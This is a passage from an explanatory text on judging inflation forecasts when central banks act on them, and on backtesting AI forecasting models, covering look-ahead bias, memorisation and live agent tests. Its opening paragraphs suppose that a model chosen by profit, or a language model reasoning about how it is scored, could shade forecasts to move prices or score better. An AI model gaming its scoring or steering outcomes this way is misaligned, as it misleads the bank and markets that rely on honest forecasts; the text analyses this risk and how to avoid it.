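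Trading firms have much more data. A firm that makes thousands of forecasts a day could collect 29,000 within weeks. It may also select its models by profit instead of accuracy, which can make the reward for influencing prices large. Krueger and colleagues give the example of publicly predicting that an asset will rise in value while holding it. A firm might end up with a model that moves prices in its favour, even if nobody intended or tested for this.

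Language models could also steer outcomes without training that rewards it, because they can reason about their situation during use. In the asset-market experiment by Saxena and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the other participants would forecast. If a model has information that its forecast will be published and scored, it could in principle infer that an exaggerated forecast would score better. None of these experiments shows a model doing this with real inflation forecasts, but a central bank using a language model to forecast could not rule it out by checking how the developer trained it.

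A bank can largely avoid the incentive by choosing between models only on data from before their use, or by withholding the forecasts of the versions it compares. Under the first option, a model can't learn from its own period of use how people respond to it, so the staff have to estimate that response themselves.

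## What forecast errors show when policy responds to the forecast

People usually judge a forecaster by comparing old forecasts with what happened, but this can mislead if a central bank acted on the forecasts. Economists often explain the problem with a thermostat. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days and the rooms stay at 20°C all winter. Someone with records of only the outdoor and indoor temperatures would find no relationship between them, and might conclude that cold weather doesn't cool houses.

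Suppose that a central bank's staff correctly forecast what inflation would be if the bank did nothing, and that the bank fully offsets every predicted deviation from its 2% target. The staff forecast 1%, 4%, 3% and 5% in successive years, but inflation is close to 2% every year, so their correct forecasts look like false alarms. An outsider who predicted 2% every year would have a better record than the staff, although the bank could not have kept inflation at 2% by using the outsider's forecasts.

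Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, asked whether forecasting regressions can show how useful an indicator is to policymakers. The standard regression for judging forecasts, which Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced in 1969, fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = intercept + slope × forecast

If forecasts are right on average whatever their level, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Economists call such forecasts rational. The table gives the slope an evaluator would find if the bank took its staff's forecasts at face value. The worthless forecasts vary at random, independently of where inflation is heading.

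| Share of the predicted deviation that the bank offsets | Slope with perfect forecasts | Slope with worthless forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 0 | −1.0 |
| 120% | −0.2 | −1.2 |

A slope of zero therefore fits both perfect forecasts that the bank fully offset and worthless ones that it ignored. An evaluator who knows what share the bank offset can tell the two cases apart by adding that share to the slope, which gives 1 for the perfect forecasts and 0 for the worthless ones.

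### A forecaster who is unsure how the committee will react

The staff could instead forecast inflation including the bank's response. If they know exactly what the response will be, they can publish a self-consistent forecast, and the errors will show their skill again. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu examine what happens when they know it only roughly. Their model resembles the earlier example of a self-defeating forecast, except that the strength of the response is uncertain and the committee works out the underlying state of the economy instead of taking the forecast at face value:

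inflation = state + strength × (target − state inferred from the forecast) + random error

The state is the inflation rate to expect if the committee does nothing, and only the forecaster observes it. The committee knows how strongly it will respond, but the forecaster knows only the mean and variance of that strength. This uncertainty is realistic because committee members disagree and the staff can't be sure who will prevail. The forecaster minimizes its average squared error, which counts guesses that are too high and too low equally.

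In equilibrium, the committee correctly understands how the forecaster turns the state into a forecast, and the forecaster can't reduce the error by reporting something else. The forecast is then

forecast = (1 − *c*) × target + *c* × state

where *c* = ½ − average strength + ½ × √(1 − 4 × variance)

An equilibrium of this form exists only if the variance is at most 0.25. Take a target of 2%, a state of 4%, and a committee that is equally likely to offset 10% or 90% of the gap. The average strength is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so *c* is 0.3 and

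forecast = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6%

The committee infers from the 2.6% forecast that the state is 4%. Inflation will be 3.8% if the committee responds weakly and 2.2% if it responds strongly, or 3.0% on average. The best forecast is therefore 0.4 points below expected inflation. The table shows why the forecaster doesn't raise it, by listing how the committee would respond to other forecasts. It omits the random error, which affects every row equally.

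| Forecast | State the committee infers | Inflation, weak response | Inflation, strong response | Average inflation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50% | 3.67% | 3.83% | 2.50% | 3.17% | 0.89 |
| 2.60% | 4.00% | 3.80% | 2.20% | 3.00% | 0.80 |
| 2.75% | 4.50% | 3.75% | 1.75% | 2.75% | 1.00 |
| 3.00% | 5.33% | 3.67% | 1.00% | 2.33% | 2.22 |

A forecast of 2.75% would be right on average, but it would alarm the committee more and prompt a larger response. Because the strength of that response is unknown, inflation would be harder to predict. The forecaster therefore accepts a small bias in return for steadier inflation.

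An evaluator who collected many such forecasts, for different states, would find

expected inflation = −1.33 + 1.67 × forecast

Under standard tests, a forecaster counts as rational only if the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, so a forecaster who cannot do any better would fail. The forecast is biased towards the target from both sides, so the direction of the error changes when the state is below target. If the state is 1%, the forecast is 1.7% and expected inflation is 1.5%, so the forecast is now too high.

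The bias disappears if the forecaster can predict the committee's response. If the forecaster knew that the committee would offset exactly half of the gap, the forecast and expected inflation would both be 3.0%. A central bank that explains its reaction function therefore also makes its forecasters easier to judge. The bias is smaller but does not disappear if the committee takes the forecast at face value. The best forecast is then 3.24%, and expected inflation is 3.38%.

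The result also depends on the forecaster being free to adjust each forecast. If the staff could commit to always reporting expected inflation, they would publish 3.0%, the committee would again infer a state of 4%, and the average squared error would fall from 0.80 to 0.64 with no bias. An ordinary machine-learning model comes close to such a commitment because it applies a fixed rule fitted to past outcomes. The ECB's forest cannot shade its forecasts to calm the Governing Council, the way staff who adjust forecasts by judgment can.

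### The Federal Reserve's record from 1980 to 2019

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer their model as a possible explanation for two patterns in the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts. For every quarter from 1980 to 2019, they calculated the average error and the regression slope of the four-quarter-ahead forecasts over the preceding ten years. The average error kept the same sign for long periods but switched sign over time. The slope was close to one from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again at the end of the 1990s. It then fell sharply and was clearly negative by the mid-2000s. For about the last ten years of the sample, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

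The model can produce all of these slopes. The next table keeps the variance at 0.16, the target at 2% and the state at 4%, and changes only how much of the gap the committee offsets on average.

| Average share offset | Forecast | Expected inflation | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% | 3.0% | −1.33 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 2.2% | 2.6% | −4.00 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 4.00 | −1.00 |
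| 100% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.00 | 0 |

The last row is the thermostat case again. Expected inflation is 2% whatever the forecast is, even though the committee can work out the state exactly from the forecast.

However, the last two rows also require the staff to forecast inflation below the target because it is heading above the target, and the committee to take that low forecast as a sign of high inflation. In the model's equilibrium, this happens whenever the slope is below one. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu accept that this may seem odd but point out that the forecast already includes the policy response. It is still hard to believe that the Federal Reserve's staff worked this way for years. If their forecasts were at least partly conditional, as seems likely, a simpler explanation is that the committee offset most of the deviations the staff correctly predicted, which would flatten the slope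 without any such reversal.

But four quarters may be too short for either explanation. By the British estimates given earlier, a one-point rise in interest rates lowers prices by 0.3% after about a year. To offset a two-point deviation in that time, a central bank would have to raise its rate by nearly seven points. Those estimates are for small, unexpected rate changes. An anticipated response may work faster, but it would have to work much faster to explain a slope of zero.

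Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu say the errors could have other causes. The traditional explanations are that the staff used information badly or considered some errors worse than others, for example because a forecast of inflation that is too low does more damage. In *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) designed tests for forecasters whose performance changes over time. They found more evidence against rationality than earlier studies had, both in the staff's forecasts and in surveys of private forecasters. The private forecasters' errors are harder to explain by feedback, because the committee has much less reason to act on their forecasts than on its own staff's. Some of the errors probably have a cause that both groups share, such as slowness to notice that the economy has changed.

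The 160 quarterly estimates also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because neighbouring estimates share 39 of their 40 quarters. The whole record contains only about five separate decades. It does establish that a failed rationality test isn't enough to prove a central bank's forecasters incompetent.

### How to test a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast can miss because the forecaster made a mistake or because interest rates did not follow the assumed path. Suppose the staff assume a policy rate of 4% but expect 5%, and each extra point lowers inflation by 0.3 points. They publish a conditional inflation forecast of 3.0%, but their unconditional forecast, which they may never write down, is 2.7%. If inflation turns out to be 2.7%, the published forecast looks 0.3 points too high, although the staff made no mistake.

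Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, built a test on this relationship:

conditional forecast − unconditional forecast = effect of interest rates × (assumed rate − expected rate)

The full version adds up one such term for every quarter of the forecast. The researcher then tries to predict the staff's errors from information the staff had at the time, and includes the gap between the assumed and expected rates as a separate variable. The gap accounts for the part of the error that comes from the assumption. If the other information still helps predict the error, the staff did not make full use of it.

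Nobody outside the bank observes which interest rates the staff expected. Faust and Wright first assume that the staff expected the same rates as traders, whose expectations they infer from futures prices. They call this a very strong assumption. Without it, they have to use the rates the bank later set, which also reacted to later events that moved inflation. They therefore use only the part of the gap that someone could have predicted when the staff made the forecast. This part provides little information, because interest rates move smoothly and the gaps in successive quarters are nearly the same.

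The tests covered 85 forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff, from October 1988 to 1999, and 22 by the Bank of England, from 1998 to 2003. On the assumption that staff and traders expected the same interest rates, the tests showed inefficiency in both banks' forecasts. Some of this evidence was stronger than in a test that ignored the forecasts' interest-rate assumption, because removing one source of error makes the others easier to see. But using the information the forecasters had neglected would have improved the forecasts less than the simpler test suggested.

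Without the assumption, most of the evidence disappeared. Some remained against the Federal Reserve's GDP forecasts for the current and next quarter, and a little against its inflation forecasts a few quarters ahead. There was none against the Bank of England's forecasts, but the sample had only 22 of them, too few to reveal much. In the 2008 published version, Faust and Wright concluded that poor forecasting can go unnoticed for longer when central banks report conditional forecasts instead of unconditional ones. A bank that wants to learn from its errors could at least record its unconditional forecast privately and later compare it with the outcome.

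### What the Bank of England's errors show

In August 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year. Inflation peaked at 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank had assumed, as traders did, that Bank Rate would rise by 0.45 percentage points. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), Bank Rate rose by 5.15 points.

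In the cases earlier in this section, the bank's response created errors in forecasts that were right. In Britain, the response made a large error smaller. Bank Rate rose by 4.7 points more than the forecast assumed. At 0.3% per point, that would eventually have lowered prices by about 1.4%, mostly after the peak. If the Bank had followed the assumed path, inflation would have ended up even further above the forecast. A strong policy response can therefore make a forecast that was too low look more accurate than it was, as well as make a correct warning look wrong.

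The Bank's staff separate these effects by putting the actual paths of energy prices, interest rates and government spending into their models and measuring how much of the original error disappears. Energy prices account for about four of the 8.2 points. Other global prices account for nearly one more point on the Bank's usual assumptions, and for a further two if the staff are right that firms passed on their costs unusually quickly.

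The same exercise explains most of the errors in two-year-ahead GDP forecasts, but little of the errors in inflation forecasts over the same horizon. Since mid-2021, inflation has on average been nearly two points higher than the Bank forecast two years earlier, and wage growth nearly three points higher. Feedback from policy can't explain these errors, because the Bank was raising rates by more than it had assumed and inflation still exceeded the forecast. The Bank suspects that it underestimated how strongly wages and prices were pushing each other up.

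The accuracy of these calculations depends on the model's estimate of how interest rates affect the economy, which the Bank revised because of its forecast errors. Its staff now think the rate rises of those years affected the economy sooner, and had a smaller peak effect on GDP, than they had assumed.

Comparing forecasters avoids some of these problems, since they all faced the same shocks and policy. Coroneo compared the Bank's inflation forecasts with two simple methods. One assumes that inflation will stay at its latest level, and the other is an autoregressive model, a more general version of the AR(1). The table gives the average size of the errors, in percentage points.

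| Quarters ahead | 2014–18: Bank | 2014–18: no change | 2014–18: autoregressive | 2019–23: Bank | 2019–23: no change | 2019–23: autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.34 | 3.06 | 3.57 | 3.04 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 2.23 | 1.35 | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

The Bank's forecasts were usually more accurate than the autoregressive model's, but in 2019–23 the model did slightly better two and three years ahead. Each half covers only 20 quarters, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The Bank's advantage was statistically significant on every measure of error only in 2014–18, for the current quarter and for two years ahead.

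The Bank's own evaluation, which covers 2015 to 2025, had similar results. The Bank's inflation forecasts two and three years ahead were about as accurate as those of outside forecasters and statistical models. COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, had errors about 10% smaller at those horizons when staff ran it without their usual judgment. But they used a recent version of the model, in which the Bank had improved the treatment of energy prices after the energy shock, so the comparison overstates the model's advantage.

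Such comparisons can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. Coroneo suggests that professional forecasters' numbers may resemble the Bank's partly because they assume the same path for interest rates. If they all misjudge how the Bank will respond, they will all miss by a similar amount, and the Bank will look no worse than average.

Errors at the shortest horizons are easier to interpret, because policy has had no time to affect the outcome. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that the Bank reacted too slowly to these errors. Unpredictable shocks explain part of its failure, they say, but a run of large and growing one-step-ahead errors in the same direction was enough to detect that the trend had changed and to correct the next forecast. The thermostat problem does not undermine this criticism,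 though it would undermine one based on errors two years ahead.

### Why a central bank can't simply follow private forecasts

A central bank that doubts its own forecasts might use private ones. In the 1990s, economists discussed whether a central bank could set its interest rate so that private inflation forecasts equalled its target. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) showed that a strict version of this policy is typically impossible if forecasters understand it.

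Suppose that private forecasters know where inflation is heading and the bank doesn't. If they expect the bank to hit its 2% target, they forecast 2%, whether inflation would otherwise be 4% or 1%. The bank sees the same forecast in both cases, so it can't tell whether to lower inflation or raise it. It will therefore miss its target, and the forecasters will have been wrong to expect 2%.

A bank could try to come close by reacting very strongly to small deviations. Bernanke and Woodford's model has slow-moving prices and several kinds of shock, but a simpler one is enough to show the difficulty. Let the bank lower inflation by *k* points for every point by which the private forecast exceeds 2%. Forecasters who know this will publish

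forecast = (state + 2*k*) / (1 + *k*)

| Strength of response (*k*) | Forecast if the state is 4% | Forecast if the state is 1% | Change in inflation if the bank misreads the forecast by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.11% | 1.44% | 0.08 points |
| 4 | 2.40% | 1.80% | 0.4 points |
| 19 | 2.10% | 1.95% | 1.9 points |
| 99 | 2.02% | 1.99% | 9.9 points |

As the bank gets closer to its target, the forecasts show less of the variation it needs to respond to. With a *k* of 99, a rounding error would move inflation more than any shock. Bernanke and Woodford likewise found that policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly. They also found that more general rules based on forecasts make an economy particularly prone to several self-consistent paths for inflation, with nothing to determine which one people will expect. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful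 information, but a central bank ultimately has to rely on its own explicit model.

Bernanke and Woodford left one way for the central bank to use private knowledge. Woolsey (2011) explains in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast* that the bank can put private estimates of the underlying shocks, such as shocks to the economy's productive capacity, into its own model. An estimate of capacity remains informative because it doesn't drift towards 2% when people trust the central bank.

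Woolsey, who wants central banks to target total spending instead of inflation, objects that the argument assumes every forecaster knows the one true model of the economy. Real forecasters disagree, and none has all the information, so he would combine their forecasts with the bank's own. Athanasios Orphanides makes a related point in a study of people who learn about the economy as they go. If expectations are fully rational, they add nothing to the economic data policymakers already have. If people are still learning, their expectations change over time in ways the bank can't work out from those data, so it helps to observe them.

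These replies weaken the result but don't remove the danger. Private forecasts of 3% inflation in two years could mean that price pressures are strong, or that forecasters doubt the bank's resolve. A forecast of 2% could mean that no policy change is needed, or that forecasters expect the bank to raise rates sharply. The bank needs other evidence to tell these cases apart. In a speech the Federal Reserve published in 2004, Bernanke suggested that market prices might help check and perhaps improve the Fed's inflation forecasts, a more modest use than setting policy by them.

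### Prediction markets and outside AI forecasts

Some economists wanted to let a market guide policy directly. Woolsey mentions proposals by Kevin Dowd and Scott Sumner in the mid-1990s for a central bank to fix the price of a futures contract on the consumer price index. The bank would have to learn from whether people bought or sold at that price. But traders who expected the policy to work would expect no profit from trading, so they would have no reason to reveal what they knew.

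On Kalshi, an American prediction market, traders can buy contracts that pay one dollar if, for example, consumer prices rise by more than 0.3% in a given month. A price of 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 40%. If the contract for more than 0.2% costs 70 cents, the implied probability of a rise between 0.2% and 0.3% is 70 − 40 = 30%. With enough such contracts, an economist can assemble a density forecast that changes by the hour.

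*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) compares market forecasts with simple benchmarks for 46 releases of US consumer price inflation and 39 of core inflation, from 30 days to one hour before each release. The market's average forecast of consumer price inflation was typically off by 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for repeating the previous month's figure and 0.27 for averaging the past six months. The market's advantage was smaller for core inflation.

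The markets added most to the consensus of professional forecasters on the risk of high inflation, and a committee that watched only the consensus would have missed this information. When a release exceeded the consensus by 0.1 points, the market's average forecast for the next one stayed close to the new consensus, but the probability that traders gave to monthly inflation above 0.3% rose by about 4.7 percentage points. These probabilities also helped to predict when high inflation would occur, including in months when the average forecast did not point to it.

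Bernanke and Woodford's problem hardly arises here, because a central bank can't change an inflation figure due within 30 days. The accuracy of these markets is therefore evidence of traders' skill, and a bank can safely use the market prices in a nowcast. It can't assume that a market in inflation two years ahead would be equally informative. If traders trusted the bank to meet its 2% target, their average forecast would settle near 2% whatever the state of the economy. The risks around that average might still be informative, since a bank can't offset shocks that nobody has foreseen, but Angelini's data are too short-term to test this.

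An exchange could try to avoid the problem by selling conditional contracts, but their prices would reflect the same correlation that misleads BISTRO. For example, a contract might pay out based on inflation in two years if the committee raises its rate next month, and be refunded if it doesn't. Traders might expect higher inflation after a rise, even if they know that the rise itself lowers inflation, because rises usually follow signs of high inflation.

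A central bank that buys forecasts from an AI company faces much the same problem as one that watches a market. Like those from BISTRO and the ECB's forest, forecasts from a model trained on past inflation assume the central bank's usual response, and if the committee relaxes because of them, it removes that response. Using several such models wouldn't help, because their forecasts would probably all assume the same response.

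The remedy, which follows from Faust and Wright's equation, is for the committee to ask for the interest-rate path that goes with the inflation forecast. Without it, the committee can't tell whether the forecast supports a rate change. For example, an outside model might forecast inflation of 2.1% in two years and a policy rate two points higher than today's. If each point lowers inflation by 0.3 points, inflation would be about 2.7% with the rate unchanged, so the forecast supports raising it. If the model instead expects the rate to stay where it is, the same 2.1% forecast supports leaving it there.

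## Whether AI models' scores on past data predict their performance in use

A central bank choosing an AI model usually can't wait years to see how the model's forecasts turn out. It can run a backtest, in which the model forecasts past years and the staff compare the results with what happened. A model that scores well in a backtest may forecast less well in use. It may already have had information about the past outcomes, a flaw economists call look-ahead bias. The economy may also behave differently once the bank acts on the model's forecasts.

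### A language model "forecasts" 2019 to 2023

Look-ahead bias is most obvious in language models, because their training texts contain the main inflation figures many times. In an early study at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) tested PaLM, a Google model that Gemini has since replaced. They told PaLM to assume a date, such as 15 February 2020, and to forecast American inflation for the current quarter and the next four without using information from after that date. They did this for each quarter from early 2019 to early 2023, repeating the requests because the answers varied. PaLM's average squared errors were lower than those of the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons.

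PaLM's information was typically only a few days old, so it covered nearly all the inflation figures that the model was supposed to forecast. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici therefore described the forecasts as "in-sample". They also had some evidence that PaLM followed their instruction to pretend that the date was earlier. When they asked it to pretend that it was 1 January 2020, it answered that Queen Elizabeth II, who died in 2022, was alive. Its forecast from February 2020 was also less accurate than it would have been if PaLM had simply looked up the outcomes. The forecast showed inflation rising gently from 1.7% to 2.1% over a year, with no sign of the pandemic.

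### Why instructions to ignore the future fail

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested such instructions on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They first asked the model directly for past figures. For 1990 to September 2023, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 points for GDP growth. For the months after its training data end, the average errors were 0.26 and 0.95 points.

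Researchers then told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after its training data end, it was right only 40% of the time, but the study has only about five such quarters, so that probably means two out of five. The nearly identical scores before and after 2010 are much stronger evidence that the model was recalling growth figures instead of predicting them.

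Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that no instructions to a model can establish whether its forecasts come from skill or memory. A correct forecast could come from either, and a model that remembers the outcome may still give a wrong one by imitating what a forecaster of the time would have written. PaLM's failure to foresee the pandemic therefore doesn't show that it forecast without using its memory of later events. Training a model to forget doesn't solve the problem, because an outsider can't tell whether the information is gone or the model has only learned not to output it.

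Hiding names and dates may not stop a model from recognising past data. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from the transcript of a call with investors, even though the researchers had removed all names, numbers, places and dates. Economic data can be just as easy to recognise. For example, April 2020 is the only month in which the American unemployment rate rose by ten percentage points.

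A model's memory of later events can also distort tasks that don't look like forecasting. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis may label an optimistic 2007 article about housing as negative. Backtests of trading programs that score the tone of central bank statements can have the same flaw.

*Fake Date Tests*, by Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) of the Bank of Russia, describes a simple way to detect whether a model is relying on memory when it forecasts past data. One of their prompts gave the state of the American economy in May 2005, including a policy rate of 3.0%, and told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. Kimi-K2 Instruct reasoned from the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s and forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 2006. That was correct, but the answer could have come from either reasoning or memory. To test for this, the researchers give a model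 the same figures and the same limit on its knowledge, but state a date long after the model's release. If the model follows the instruction, its forecasts should be distributed as before. None of the models they tested passed.

A second version of the test in *Fake Date Tests* also looks for what the paper calls context bias. A model has background information, such as policy measures and officials' speeches, about periods in its training data but not about the months after its release. It could therefore do better on past data than in use, even if it had memorised no inflation figures. Every model failed this version too, although the failures could reflect either kind of bias. The paper used one strict prompt, and a different one might give different results. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model's apparent accuracy depends on what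 it has memorised, though tests of this kind can only detect a flawed backtest, not correct it.

### Live forecasts compared with backdated ones

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the San Francisco Fed and two universities, measured how much a backtest can mislead. From May 2024 to June 2025, the economists asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour to forecast American inflation for the current month and the next twelve. They later backtested the same model by giving it the same request with dates from January 2019 to April 2024. The table compares its forecasts for the current month, or nowcasts, with those the Cleveland Fed publishes daily. The errors are root mean square errors in percentage points, calculated from the study's squared errors.

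| Period | GPT-4 Turbo | Cleveland Fed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, backdated, within the training data | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| May 2023 to April 2024, backdated, after the training data | 0.48 | 0.13 | 3.6 |
| May 2024 to June 2025, live | 0.28 | 0.10 | 2.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo's errors were smaller in live use because inflation had become steadier, so the ratio of its errors to the Cleveland Fed's is a better measure than their size alone. A backtest on the training period would have put the model's errors at 1.5 times the Cleveland Fed's, but in live use they were nearly three times as large as the Fed's. The model also got the direction of the monthly change in inflation wrong 54% of the time in live use, compared with 24% in the training period.

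The model's memory of the outcomes explains only part of this gap. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access, so its live forecasts relied on old information, while the Cleveland Fed used the latest data. The model's forecasts for the following year hardly changed from month to month. When Alam and colleagues gave it search results, its forecasts changed more but were not necessarily more accurate.

Some of the forecasts also appear to reflect recall of later data. Among those backdated to May 2021, 17.5% put inflation in May 2022 at exactly 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.5%.

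### Simulated forecasters and committees

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) used a language model to imitate the survey's participants. They told the model to answer as each participant and gave it that person's personal characteristics, the data available at the time and the median forecasts from the previous survey. The simulated panel forecast 23 economic variables from 1999 to 2023. Its forecasts resembled the human ones and were often more accurate at medium and long horizons. The researchers think this is because the model can extract hidden information from past human forecasts. But supplying only data from the time doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Memory of the actual outcomes would also help most at long horizons, because human forecasters make their largest errors there.

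In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), Giulia Iadisernia and Carolina Camassa gave GPT-4o 2,368 personas and had it answer 50 rounds of the ECB's survey of forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. The same doubt applies here, because most of those rounds took place before GPT-4o's training cutoff.

Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair simulated the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee with a group of AI agents. Alam and colleagues report that Kazinnik and Sinclair tested the simulation against newly released minutes, which could not have been in the model's training data. This is a cleaner test than one on data the model may have seen. But the committee holds only eight scheduled meetings a year and often leaves its rate unchanged, so a simulation could match most of a year's decisions just by predicting no change.

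Researchers can also test an old model on events after its training data end. *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026), a Bank of England working paper, uses GPT-3.5 Turbo because its training data end in September 2021, just before British inflation surged. The paper compares the model's answers with those of households in the Bank's survey of attitudes to inflation. The model couldn't have memorised the surge, but the comparison mainly tests whether its answers resemble those of households, who often misjudge inflation themselves.

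### How revised data mislead a numerical model

A model that isn't trained on text can also have look-ahead bias, because statistical offices revise their figures after publishing them. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites research in which the average revision to US GDP growth exceeds one percentage point at an annual rate. A model trained on the revised figures learns from information that no forecaster had at the time.

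Suppose that each extra point of true GDP growth raises inflation by half a point in the following year, and that nothing else moves inflation. A model trained and tested on fully revised data will find this link and forecast inflation perfectly in the backtest. In use, it receives only the first estimate of growth. If that estimate is typically off by one point, the inflation forecast will typically be off by half a point.

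Training on first estimates makes the model's forecasts slightly more accurate. If true growth typically varies by two points around its average and the errors in the first estimates are random, the model will add only 0.4 points of inflation for each point of reported growth, and its typical error will fall from 0.50 to 0.45 points. The main benefit is that a backtest on first estimates will show this error instead of zero.

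*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that language models return a mixture of first estimates and revised figures for GDP growth. Telling a model to use only data available on a certain date doesn't reliably remove the revisions.

### Models without knowledge of the future

*Large Language Models* (2024) sets out an econometric framework for using these models. It argues, more hopefully than Lopez-Lira and colleagues, that economists can manage leakage from training data by choosing their models and research designs carefully. Some researchers have trained a series of language models, each only on text up to a certain year. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that the cost has kept these models several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. A backtest of such a model can avoid leakage, but it reveals little about how well a much larger one would forecast.

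Numerical models are cheaper to train, which makes a stricter solution possible. Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST, a model with about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Amazon's Chronos-2. They trained it in two stages:

1. The model practised on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, sudden jumps and other patterns. These contained no real data, so the model could not memorise any outcomes.
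2. For each month from August 1999 to December 2024, the researchers took American economic data exactly as published at the time. They fitted standard statistical models to these data, generated simulated histories from them and fine-tuned MACROCAST on the results. They also used reshuffled stretches of the original data. The fine-tuning took nine minutes, so they could repeat it every month.

Each forecast was compared with the figure published about six months after its target month. The table gives each model's typical error divided by that of the AR(1) model, the simple benchmark in BISTRO's tests. Each entry is the median of this ratio across 123 economic series, excluding forecasts for the first half of 2020. The Bayesian vector autoregression is a standard statistical model that forecasts many series together.

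| Months ahead | MACROCAST | Chronos-2 | Bayesian vector autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.959 | 0.952 | 1.007 |
| 1 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 1.017 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 1.013 |
| 12 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.029 |

MACROCAST beat the simple model for roughly 80% of the combinations of series and horizon, but usually by a small margin. Its median advantage was 4% for the current month and 0.5% a year ahead. It did much better on employment, where its errors were 25% smaller one month ahead and 10% smaller a year ahead. Its advantage on the Federal Reserve's policy rate shrank from 14% one month ahead to 1% a year ahead.

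Chronos-2 may have trained on some of the outcomes in this test, yet it did no better overall. This suggests numerical models gain less from look-ahead bias than language models do. But Chronos-2 also lacked the monthly fine-tuning on economic data, which could have offset any gain from having seen the outcomes. Other researchers found that its lead over a vector autoregression was largest during crises, but this result is hard to interpret if its training data included those crises. Even MACROCAST's test involved some hindsight, because the researchers used later studies to decide how to transform each series.

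### Live tests of AI agents

The surest remedy is to record forecasts before the outcome exists. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models with web search make hourly nowcasts of 16 American indicators for November 2025 to March 2026. They compared these nowcasts with the median forecast of the economists Bloomberg surveys before each release.

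The researchers' main score is based on how share prices react to economic surprises. For each release, they calculated how far the model's last nowcast was from the economists' median forecast. They used past data to estimate how much share prices would move if that difference turned out to be the surprise, and compared the estimate with the actual movement in the 35 minutes around the release. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the economists, and +1 means it predicted the price movements perfectly. Even someone who knew every figure in advance would score below 1, because share prices also move for other reasons.

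GPT-5 scored +0.004, a tie with the economists. The other three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, scored somewhat lower. The models tended to beat the economists on production and housing, but two measures of consumer prices and retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. The models' results are therefore weakest for inflation, which matters most to central banks. Tests for copying found no evidence that the models had simply repeated the economists' median or the Federal Reserve's nowcasts.

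Zhao and colleagues also simulated bets on three of the indicators. The Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg economists beat all four models on consumer prices. On GDP, three of the models beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but none beat the New York Fed's. These results are less precise than they look. All 1,423 hourly bets that GPT-5 placed in one GDP window depended on a single published figure.

The models responded to news when they could search the web. On 8 April 2026, GPT-5's nowcast of annual inflation for March jumped from about 2.7% to about 3%, close to the figure published two days later. A report that day had shown an unexpectedly large fall in petrol stocks, and the Federal Reserve's minutes had mentioned the risk of higher inflation.

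In July and August 2026, the researchers tested whether a team of agents would do better than one. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the team, one agent coordinated the work, another did the research and a third checked it. The team scored +0.020 and the single agent −0.080, mainly because the team departed less from the economists' median. The team predicted the direction of the surprise correctly 54% of the time, against 38% for the single agent. Two months of releases are too few to show that such a team beats economists.

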